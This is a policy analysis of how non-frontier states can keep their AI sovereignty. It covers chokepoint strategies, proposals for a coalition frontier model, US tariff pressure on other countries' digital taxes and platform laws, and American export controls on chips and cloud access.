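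In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. American security agencies limit who may use the best models, so only some countries have access. The best strategy for some middle powers is to hold a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think such positions are valuable in almost every future, and especially in those most dangerous for middle powers.

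The speed of progress and the size of the gap also help in judging the other strategies. If progress is slow but the gap is large, a joint model project has time to catch up and a reserve of chips keeps its value longer. If the gap is small, open models can do nearly everything, so the threat to switch is credible and a country gains most from training people to use AI well. If progress is also fast, new abilities reach everyone within months, and a government that has committed its purchases for five years may be left with outdated systems. A national copy of the best model would add least if progress were slow and the gap small.

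Nobody knows how large the gap will be, and experts disagree about how much even a small one matters. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a model near the frontier is enough for most uses, from shipping to health care. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Reed, 2026), Leicht said that a lead of a few months might matter little as long as factories take two years to turn a discovery into a product. But he thinks that if AI also speeds up the factories, each lead could help produce the next.

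### What a serious attempt would take

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) makes the harshest criticism of current efforts. Leicht wrote it in June, after an American export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model. He thinks the order was about domestic security and that nobody in Washington had seriously considered its effect on allies. If so, regulators and diplomats from non-frontier states have little influence over what happens at the frontier. Leicht is not certain that frontier AI will prove decisive or that the United States will stay unpredictable, but he argues that if both turn out to be true, a country has to own a frontier system or live at the mercy of those who do. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre", including European research subsidies that are far too small and would bring results too late.

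He roughly estimates that a competitive project would cost $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring the total to $600 billion in December 2026. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, enough to fill thirty of the largest gigafactories planned in Europe. The EU has invited bids for up to seven gigafactories. Brookings puts the hoped-for public and private funding for these at €30 billion, and expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

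Leicht told Reed that the rich democracies could afford the project if Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea all paid. But in *The Moonshot* he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. That would leave the EU, Canada and Australia to split the cost, without South Korea's memory chips or Japan's industrial strength as bargaining tools.

The United States could also refuse to export the chips or deny the project's engineers access to American coding systems, which now do much of the work in frontier laboratories. It might raise tariffs or share less intelligence. It might also offer one member large data centres and free access to chips in return for leaving. Leicht therefore proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not easily withdraw.

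Some evidence already supports this worry. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the American AI Opportunity Statement of June. According to Brookings, the draft says that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was probably China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. The draft is undated, and it is unclear whether anyone sent it.

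Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen, because no treasury would fund it without a business case. His first choice is for allies to make themselves indispensable within an American-led supply chain. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he advises each country to specialise in a step needed to turn AI progress into real-world effects, such as the clinical trials or manufacturing that a new medicine still requires.

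Forethought, a research organisation, has a related plan in which middle powers would host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and buy shares in the companies. But a company's guarantee cannot override an order from its own government. And if a country uses AI widely, a cut-off would cost the developer sales but might stop the country's hospitals and banks from working.

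Leicht's criticism is strongest against governments that want full independence without spending much, and weaker against those that only want to keep control of their own laws. A Canadian model would not protect Canada from a country with overwhelming military AI. But even one well behind the frontier might let Canada refuse to repeal a testing law, if it could run essential services tolerably well while access to frontier models was suspended.

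Many projects would fail even this easier test. Brookings cites Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards but had little capital and nobody responsible for a product. Governments could test a new project by temporarily switching a hospital or tax office to it and seeing what stops working.

### Small and poor states without a scarce input

A plan designed for Japan may be of little use to Malawi, which has no equivalent of ASML and cannot easily create one. A single chip factory often costs more than $10 billion (Atlas Institute, 2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* adds that middle powers, unlike the least developed countries, already have working bureaucracies and industries that AI can improve.

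The Brookings plan would make this inequality part of the coalition's rules. Members would get rights to shared computing and inventions in proportion to what they contribute, whether money, technology, energy, data, purchasing commitments or market access. This discourages free riding. A poor country with cheap, reliable electricity might qualify by hosting computers, but most poor countries have much less to offer, so they would receive much less.

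They still have reason to want more suppliers. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes how a Latin American government that runs its power grid or ports on a foreign company's AI could lose access to updates in a diplomatic dispute. It may therefore hesitate to challenge the company. A third supplier would strengthen the government's position even if it never switched, as long as switching was practical. ECFR's offer to poorer countries would help in this way, but only if the coalition sold something they could afford and run with few engineers. A clinic without a reliable internet connection, for example, could make little use of time on a German supercomputer.

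Smaller states can also bargain without joining a bloc. *US-China AI Competition* (Hass, 2025) advises Southeast Asian countries to keep a balance between American and Chinese technology, since siding with one would leave them fewer options. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, though the State Department's draft letter suggests that the United States may not accept dual membership for long. A coalition of middle powers would help these countries most if they could buy from it without giving up their other suppliers.

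Poor states could also pool their markets. If African governments recognised one another's model tests, a developer that refused to be tested in Kenya would risk losing customers in many other countries. This costs far less than a training run and needs no permission from richer states. But regulators would have to trust one another's work, and the countries would need enough customers between them that a developer would mind losing them.

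### Whether the coalition would impose its own rules

A coalition strong enough to resist the United States will also be strong enough to pressure Peru. Tapscott writes that rich democracies should not make rules for all humanity. He wants them to apply their principles to their own companies and institutions first, and to use their combined influence to seek wider agreements. He also wants them to license and inspect the most powerful systems.

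Canada and the EU already want to influence the rules for others. Clubic reports that the Canadian government has proposed an international council for frontier models, based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation and draws its members mostly from the G20. European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in Montreal that the risks are worldwide but rules like the EU's do not exist internationally. Peru has no seat on the Financial Stability Board. Unless the new council admitted more countries than the board does, Peru might have to follow AI standards it had no part in writing.

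The strongest members of a coalition could limit the policy choices of the weakest, as an AI superpower could. Chatham House warns that countries which align with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards and values against their own preferences. A small country whose schools and hospitals ran on European systems could end up in a similar position with the EU. Under the Brookings plan, members could still work with American or Chinese companies, except in ways that undermined the coalition's security. If a large majority decided which dealings did so, it could in effect forbid a small member to buy Chinese equipment for its ports.

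A coalition member would probably lose less autonomy than a state dependent on a single superpower, because it could leave and buy from the United States or China again. That option becomes less useful as hospitals and ministries build their work around the shared systems. A small state should therefore ask the coalition for the same supply guarantees it would want from the United States, and for the right to move its data and software elsewhere. Rules that protect the shared computers from theft or misuse are reasonable conditions of membership. Requiring a member to copy the EU's AI Act before its hospitals may use those computers would be external imposition, even if the demand came from middle powers.

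## Pressure on other states' AI and digital laws

A government can lose control of its AI policy even if it joins no AI treaty. Opponents of global rules see a worldwide agreement as the main threat to national choice, while supporters of pooling sovereignty think a large state can already use trade to get much of what it wants from a smaller one. Recent cases involving digital taxes and platform rules mostly support the second view. There is much less evidence about AI laws, partly because few states have binding ones that others could press them to drop.

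### How much AI law there is to press against

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions is the best baseline. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They included a text if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such systems. They recorded a gap only after finishing the search and sending the results to an outside expert. They found 101 texts with 382 relevant provisions.

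Only twenty of the 101 texts are binding, and most of those regulate something narrower than model development. Brazil has binding rules on how its courts use AI and on synthetic material in election campaigns. An Australian standard binds online service providers. India requires internet platforms to report certain offences. The United Arab Emirates' only binding provisions are in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

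Only the EU and South Korea have binding duties that cover the whole economy and reach the providers of general-purpose models. The EU's duties also apply in France and Germany, which the study counts separately. Japan and Kenya address all four subjects in the study (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reports) without any binding law. Chile and Nigeria have only bills, and South Africa has nothing that met the study's test.

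Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but they later count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a requirement. The article asks companies to make an effort to have certain systems certified, so the abstract is probably more accurate.

A low count of binding laws is not evidence of foreign pressure. One Chilean expert told the researchers that companies, academics and civil society all opposed Chile's bill at public hearings. That expert and a second said the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. A Canadian expert attributed Canada's preference for sectoral rules to a policy of commercialising AI. The count may also understate how much governments regulate, because it covers what the texts require, not what companies do. A Japanese interviewee said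 companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

### Canada's digital services tax

Canada abandoned its digital services tax two days after an explicit US tariff threat. The Digital Services Tax Act of 2024 imposed a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week. On 29 June, Canada's finance department announced that the government would rescind the tax so that the talks could resume.

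The cause is unusually clear because Canada's finance department itself gave the trade talks with the United States as its reason for dropping the digital services tax. Canadian business groups had also opposed the tax, but for years they had failed to get it removed. The parliamentary budget officer had expected it to raise about C$7 billion over five years. In Krasner's terms this was coercion, although it was probably not unlawful intervention.

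Canada's concession restarted the talks but achieved little else. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods that fall outside the North American trade agreement to 35 per cent, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. Canada had received no promise about future tariffs, so the United States could make another demand at any time.

Other governments faced similar pressure with different results. India abolished its 6 per cent levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. Britain kept its 2 per cent digital services tax in its trade deal with the United States that May. The threats have also become larger. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports a social media post in which Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes.

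### The agreement between the United States and Malaysia

Malaysia, Cambodia and Thailand promised the United States not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies (Pepper, Plowgian and Turley, 2025). Malaysia did so in an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade signed on 26 October 2025. In return, the United States would hold its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent and charge nothing on some products. Cambodia signed a similar agreement, and Thailand signed a framework for one. None of the three countries had such a tax at the time, according to Regfollower, a tax news service.

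The full text, in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, contains three more limits on digital policy. Malaysia may not discriminate against American digital services. It must consult the United States before it makes a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". It may not make American companies hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), adds that Malaysia will not require American social media platforms to pay into a domestic fund.

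#### What the clauses would mean for an AI law

Suppose Malaysia required developers to submit highly capable models for testing before release. If the testers only asked the models questions, as any customer can, the law would probably not breach the source-code clause. A footnote also preserves Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest.

A routine demand for a model's weights or training methods would be much harder to defend. The agreement lets a regulator obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, which does not include testing every model in advance. The United States could also challenge a compute threshold if nearly all the models above it were American, by arguing that the law discriminated "in fact" even though its text treated all companies alike.

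Another clause requires Malaysia to admit American goods that meet American standards without further conformity assessment. A Malaysian regulator that wanted to test the AI in an imported hospital scanner might therefore have to accept the American test instead.

#### The alignment clauses

The economic security clauses limit Malaysia's freedom more than the digital ones do. If the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. Malaysia must also align with every unilateral American export control. If Malaysia makes a new preferential trade deal that endangers essential American interests, the United States may end the agreement after consultations and restore its earlier tariff.

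The United States gives up very little in return. An enforcement clause lets either party add tariffs to protect its security or to remedy unfair trade, so even the 19 per cent rate is not guaranteed.

Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said the duty to consult did not require American approval, according to Malay Mail (2025). That is a fair reading of the clause, but a government that ignored an American objection after consulting would have to worry about its tariff rate. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that the minister acknowledged before leaving office that the arrangement was lopsided.

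#### An agreement that never took effect

The agreement required each side to certify that it had completed its legal procedures. In February 2026 the new minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the United States had not yet ratified it (Free Malaysia Today, *ART not ratified as US focusing on similar deals with Asean countries*, 2026). On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise them. Johari then called the agreement null and void (Free Malaysia Today, *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified*, 2026). In March the risk-analysis company RANE (2026) found that neither side had sent a formal notice of termination.

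Both governments still invoke the agreement. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods to address what it calls excess manufacturing capacity. It said the rate could reach 25 per cent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari replied that the total should not exceed the agreed 19 per cent, as Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports. Malaysia has until early 2027 to argue its case.

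Malaysia therefore has no binding duty to avoid a digital tax, but it would still take a risk by introducing one.

### Tariffs on Brazil

Brazil has kept its rules and accepted the tariffs. In July 2025, in one of two separate measures, the United States added a 40 per cent tariff on most Brazilian goods, which brought the total to 50 per cent. Outlook India's *Why Is US Threatening Brazil With 25% Tariffs* (2026) describes this as retaliation for the prosecution of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro. White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision* reports that this tariff ended with the other emergency tariffs in February 2026.

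The second measure, which has more to do with digital policy, is an investigation that USTR opened on 15 July 2025 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets USTR respond to foreign practices it judges "unreasonable" even if they break no treaty. The investigation covered six subjects: digital trade and payments, preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol, and illegal deforestation.

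On 1 June 2026, the US Trade Representative (USTR) found Brazil's practices actionable in all six issue areas it had investigated. Mondaq's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices In Six Issue Areas Actionable* lists two digital complaints. The first is that Brazilian courts secretly ordered American platforms to remove political content and suspend users. The second is that the central bank favoured Pix, its own instant-payment system, which it requires larger financial institutions to offer.

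When USTR opened the investigation, it also objected to a Brazilian Supreme Court decision that made platforms liable for users' illegal posts, and to limits on sending personal data abroad, according to Mondaq's *USTR Launches Brazil 301 Investigation, Requests Comments*. In June 2026 USTR made no finding on either, so neither is affected, at least for now.

A 25 per cent US tariff on Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July. National Law Review's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026) reports that USTR intends to keep the tariff until Brazil deals with the practices it objects to. The long list of exemptions includes coffee, beef, orange juice and aircraft, which reduces the cost to Brazil of refusing to change them.

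The aircraft exemption may not last, as USTR proposed a 10 per cent duty on finished Brazilian aircraft and higher duties on sugar on 25 November. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said this would give his office "greater leverage", according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (2026). Brazil's presidency answered that Brazil "will not yield to this kind of threat" and that the real targets were Pix, digital trade and preferential agreements.

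USTR's press release does not mention Pix or technology companies. But *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026), a summary by the law firm Braumiller Group, lists insufficient reform on digital trade and payments among the reasons for the proposal, so the presidency is at least partly right. The government also connects the timing to its Digital Markets Bill, though this is a guess about American motives. The bill would regulate competition among companies such as Google and Amazon, and the government expects the lower house to vote on it before the end of the year. Comments on the proposal close on 30 December, and the hearing is on 14 January 2027.

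None of the investigation's six subjects concerns Brazil's general AI bill. The bill had been before the legislature for more than three years by July 2026, so its progress was already slow when the investigation began.

### South Korea's platform bills and its AI law

South Korea's platform rules and AI rules have fared very differently. In December 2023 its competition authority announced a law that would name the dominant online platforms in advance and ban them from certain practices, such as favouring their own products. The US Chamber of Commerce and Korean technology companies objected. The authority postponed the plan in February 2024. That September it dropped the idea of naming platforms in advance and proposed to act against them only after a suspected abuse.

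The United States increased its pressure in 2025. On 25 August, the day he met South Korean President Lee Jae-myung in Washington, Trump threatened countries that had discriminatory digital taxes, laws or rules with extra tariffs and limits on chip exports. In a joint fact sheet of 14 November, the two governments committed to ensuring that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers from digital laws, including those on platform regulation and network fees. The United States kept its tariff on most Korean goods at 15 per cent, after threatening 25 per cent.

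By the end of 2025 South Korea's National Assembly had not passed a platform law. American pressure probably made one harder to pass, but it cannot explain why the authority weakened its plan in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Korean companies had their own reasons to oppose such a law.

The promise still has value for the United States. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) reports that USTR's November 2026 proposal for South Korea follows the same pattern as Malaysia's, with a headline rate of 15 per cent and a rate of 25 per cent if USTR considers existing commitments unsatisfactory. The proposal's stated subject is manufacturing, and nobody outside USTR knows how much weight USTR would give to a new platform law.

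The AI Framework Act caused less controversy. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act and its enforcement decree set a compute threshold and require AI companies to assess and manage risks. The digital commitments in the fact sheet do not mention the Act.

South Korea eased the law's introduction by promising not to impose fines for at least a year, which both Korean start-ups and foreign companies had asked for. Schwab and colleagues found that the government was consulting on a further notice for companies above the threshold in July 2026, so it was still adding detail to the law after making its promises on platforms.

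### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

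Chatham House attributes Europe's wider turn from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash, and worry about holding back growth, without ranking these reasons.

The evidence for the two European reasons is strong. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness had alarmed governments across the EU, also called for a delay to the high-risk rules. The bodies writing the technical standards were also behind schedule, so companies would have had to comply before they knew in detail what the rules required.

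American officials did press the EU on AI. Vice-President Vance attacked excessive regulation in Paris in February 2025, and two months later the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. But that code belongs to a different part of the Act from the rules the EU postponed. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, were not postponed and have applied since August 2025. If American pressure had been the main cause of the delay, the EU would more probably have postponed those duties instead of the rules that worried European employers and manufacturers.

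The Omnibus did weaken the rules for models in one way. Schwab and colleagues note that it removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice valid for everyone, so the detailed safety commitments in the present code bind only the companies that signed it. The stated reason was that such codes have limited legal effect. The change would have pleased American officials, but that doesn't show they caused it.

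American pressure has been much heavier on the EU's platform laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts dominant platforms, and the Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal content. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American lawmakers urged Trump in July 2026 to open a Section 301 investigation into both. Trump then said the United States would investigate what he considered unfair fines on American companies, according to *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (CBS News, 2026). Both laws were still in force, whereas the EU had delayed a law that drew less American pressure and that its own companies wanted delayed.

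As far as outsiders can tell, American pressure was therefore a secondary cause of the AI Act's delay. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman firmly ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one. Between those dates it concluded a trade deal with the United States, in which both sides promised to address unjustified digital trade barriers. The deal may have made it easier for officials who wanted a delay for European reasons to win the argument.

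### The EU as a source of pressure

The EU also affects other states' policy, mainly through companies. The AI Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act can also cover a foreign company that sells nothing in the EU if people there use its system's output. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and those based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

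None of this requires another government to change its law. A Kenyan developer that sells in Germany must meet European rules for that product, but Kenya itself can set stricter rules, looser rules or none. The pressure on Kenya is indirect, since its exporters may ask it to copy the EU so that they have one set of rules to follow.

Scholars call this spread of European standards the Brussels Effect. Chatham House finds that it has not yet appeared in AI, because many states that might have copied the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards partnerships with the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues find that several governments borrowed the EU's category of high-risk systems, but none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria drafted bills with binding duties to evaluate AI, but none of the bills had passed by July 2026.

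One explanation, which Schwab and colleagues take from a 2026 paper by Christoph, is that companies can comply with AI rules in one market at a time. Privacy law, by contrast, forced them to rebuild their data storage and processing, and doing so once for the whole world was cheaper. Much of the AI Act concerns documents such as risk assessments, so a company can write them for European customers and sell the same model elsewhere without them.

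Iradukunda disputes this for frontier AI. The safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would be expensive. If so, Peruvians would benefit from European safety rules without a Peruvian law. They would have no vote on those rules, though Peru could still add its own.

The EU does set conditions for other governments in data protection. It allows personal data to flow freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission finds that the country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Japan adopted supplementary rules for data from the EU and received that approval in January 2019. South Korea made its data protection authority independent in 2020 and received approval in 2021.

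These were changes to domestic law in return for access, so they count as external imposition in the wide sense, even though both governments wanted the deal and European privacy standards were public and the same for everyone. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for approving whole countries, but the EU could create one, and a non-frontier state should watch for that more than for the fines.

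### Chinese conditions on technology policy

There is little public evidence of Chinese pressure on other states' AI laws. The nearest cases concern DeepSeek, whose app Italy blocked in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Australia, Taiwan and South Korea soon barred it from some or all government devices. The Chinese foreign ministry accused governments of turning trade and technology into political issues but did not publicly attach a penalty to the complaint.

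China has gone further over telecommunications equipment. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave journalists a list of fourteen complaints that included this ban. By then China had put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley and was restricting wine, coal and other goods.

Australia kept its Huawei ban, and China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024. The case is weaker evidence than the Canadian one, because China officially justified the duties as a response to unfairly cheap Australian exports. Most observers think Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 provoked China more than the Huawei ban, which was already two years old.

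China's commerce ministry also objected to the agreement between the United States and Malaysia, telling Malaysian officials in November 2025 that it had "grave concerns". The agreement's alignment clauses could require Malaysia to copy American restrictions on Chinese goods. A state that gives the United States or China control over part of its trade policy can therefore come under pressure from the other.

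There is more public evidence of US pressure on other states than of Chinese pressure. This may partly be because USTR publishes its complaints, findings and tariff rates, while Chinese officials more often make demands in private or leave the reason for a restriction unstated. The difference in evidence therefore does not establish that China presses other states less than the United States does.

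### What happened to each measure

| Measure | Kind of law | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Tax | United States ended trade talks and threatened a tariff, June 2025 | Dropped within two days |
| Possible digital tax in Malaysia | Tax | United States offered a 19 per cent tariff, October 2025 | Promised not to introduce one; agreement never took effect |
| Brazil's court orders to platforms and rules favouring Pix | Platforms and payments | American tariff of 25 per cent, July 2026 | Kept as of late November 2026 |
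| Brazil's Digital Markets Bill | Platforms | Proposed American duty on aircraft, if Brazil reads the motive correctly | Pending |
| South Korea's platform law | Platforms | Korean and American industry from 2024; American tariff talks in 2025 | Diluted in 2024; not passed by the end of 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | AI | No American demand in the 2025 fact sheet | Kept; fines delayed by at least a year |
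| EU duties for high-risk AI | AI | European industry, late standards, worries about growth; some American pressure | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | AI | American objections to the code of practice, April 2025 | Kept; the code binds only its signatories |
| EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | Platforms | Threat of an American trade investigation, July 2026 | Kept |
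| Australia's exclusion of Huawei | Telecoms security | Chinese trade restrictions, 2020 | Kept |
| Japan's rules for personal data from the EU | Privacy | EU's condition for free data flows | Added in 2019 |

### Why taxes and platform rules came first

Canada's cancellation of a tax is the only case in the table where a state gave in completely to a threat. The tax's cost was easy to calculate and fell mostly on a few American companies, and Canada could cancel it without putting anyone in danger. A law that requires safety tests is a less attractive target. The tests cost a large developer little compared with a 3 per cent tax on its revenue, and a government that publicly demanded the law's repeal would look responsible for any later accident.

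This protection may not last. Once regulators start to block models or impose fines, an AI law will cost American companies as much as a platform law does. Companies can already complain about such laws to USTR, which invites them each year to nominate entries for its report on foreign trade barriers. *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR's Annual Report* (Jones, 2026) announced the October 2026 submission by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology lobby. Not every nomination leads to a tariff, but USTR can open a Section 301 investigation without a new law or a foreign government's consent.

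Size probably explains some of the outcomes too. Brazil and the EU, which both have large markets, have held out so far, though the United States also exempted many of Brazil's main exports from its tariff. Canada has a large economy too, but it gave in because so much of its trade is with the United States. A state's dependence on the state threatening it seems to matter more than its wealth, but with so few cases this is only a hypothesis.

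### Laws that nobody proposed

Pressure works best when a government never drafts the law, but such cases leave almost no record. During Trump's first term, the United States opened an investigation into digital services taxes in several countries, including Brazil. It ended its investigation of Brazil in 2021 without imposing tariffs because Brazil had not adopted a tax. The investigation may have deterred Brazil, but Brazil might never have passed such a tax anyway.

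Britain is a harder case, and a more important one because it concerns frontier AI. The Labour government came to power in July 2024 promising to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Chatham House observes that the government has instead concentrated on American investment and on keeping British business conditions close to those in the United States. By September 2026 the government still had no frontier AI bill.

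No public American threat explains this. A government may drop a plan without being asked, either because it hopes for investment or because it decides that early regulation would be a mistake. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied. Records of cabinet discussions might show it, but governments usually keep those secret for decades.

The cases in the table therefore cannot show how much influence dominant states have. The table covers disputes that became public, which tend to be those where a government resisted for a while. It leaves out ministries that saw what happened to Canada and quietly chose a less contentious policy. It also leaves out governments that never wanted to regulate, and nobody knows which group is larger.

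## Control over chips, models and cloud services

A country that supplies AI technology can limit another government's choices without asking it to change its laws. In June 2026, for example, French users lost access to two of the world's most capable AI models overnight because of a letter from the US Commerce Department to an American company. US officials have more often exercised this kind of control over chips, where the effects are slower.

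### How a supplier can cut each layer

An exporter that needs a licence must apply to the US Commerce Department before shipping an advanced chip. The department can refuse the licence, delay it or attach conditions, such as a ban on sales to certain customers. A refusal harms the importing country slowly, because the chips it already has keep working.

Buying chips from another country seldom avoids American export controls. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American software or equipment, and over their resale between foreign countries. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also published guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

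A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can withdraw the model within hours, leaving customers without a copy. Software that a hospital has built around the model then stops working until engineers connect it to another model.

Losing a cloud service can be worse, because the provider also holds the customer's data and runs the customer's other programs. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended e-mail and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. An American company was thus enforcing EU sanctions in India, which had not adopted them. Microsoft restored the services within about a week, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

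This control can change a government's policy before anyone cuts off access. Malaysia, for example, may want its data centres to rent computing power to Chinese companies. If those data centres would then lose their supply of American chips, the policy is impractical, even though it remains legal under Malaysian law.

### The three tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. All other countries were in a middle group, and Hughes Hubbard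 & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) gives India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates as examples. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, so a Polish company would have faced limits that a German competitor would not.

Each country in the middle tier had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s, half the number planned for one of the EU's largest gigafactories. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The cap would have mattered a great deal to India or the Emirates but very little to Malawi.

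A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement to align its export controls, clean-energy and technology-security policies with American ones. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that a company certified by the Commerce Department could import more than six times as many chips as the cap ordinarily allowed its whole country, but it would have to reconsider its business with states under arms embargoes. American cloud companies with a similar certificate had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

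The rule set no conditions on national AI laws, but a middle-tier government that wanted more chips would have given up part of its freedom to choose trading partners.

Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rule would keep advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called it misguided. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East stayed in place. Because the caps were never enforced, there is little evidence of how many governments would have accepted the conditions for raising them.

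### What the Gulf states promised

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with separate deals. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a framework for AI cooperation. The White House said the UAE would align its national security regulations with American ones, protect American technology from diversion, and build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

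G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

These promises concern security, investment and relations with China, so both governments remained free to write their own AI laws. They also got something valuable in return, but the Emirates could offer money and cheap energy on a scale that very few states can match. Peru could at least read the terms for a larger cap under the 2025 tiers, whereas under a system of private bargains it would first have to persuade Washington to negotiate.

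### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips can rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the January 2025 rule, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a leading customer of several American clouds. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, partly for Chinese customers.

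The Commerce Department released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to about 750 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier for a university cluster, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training.

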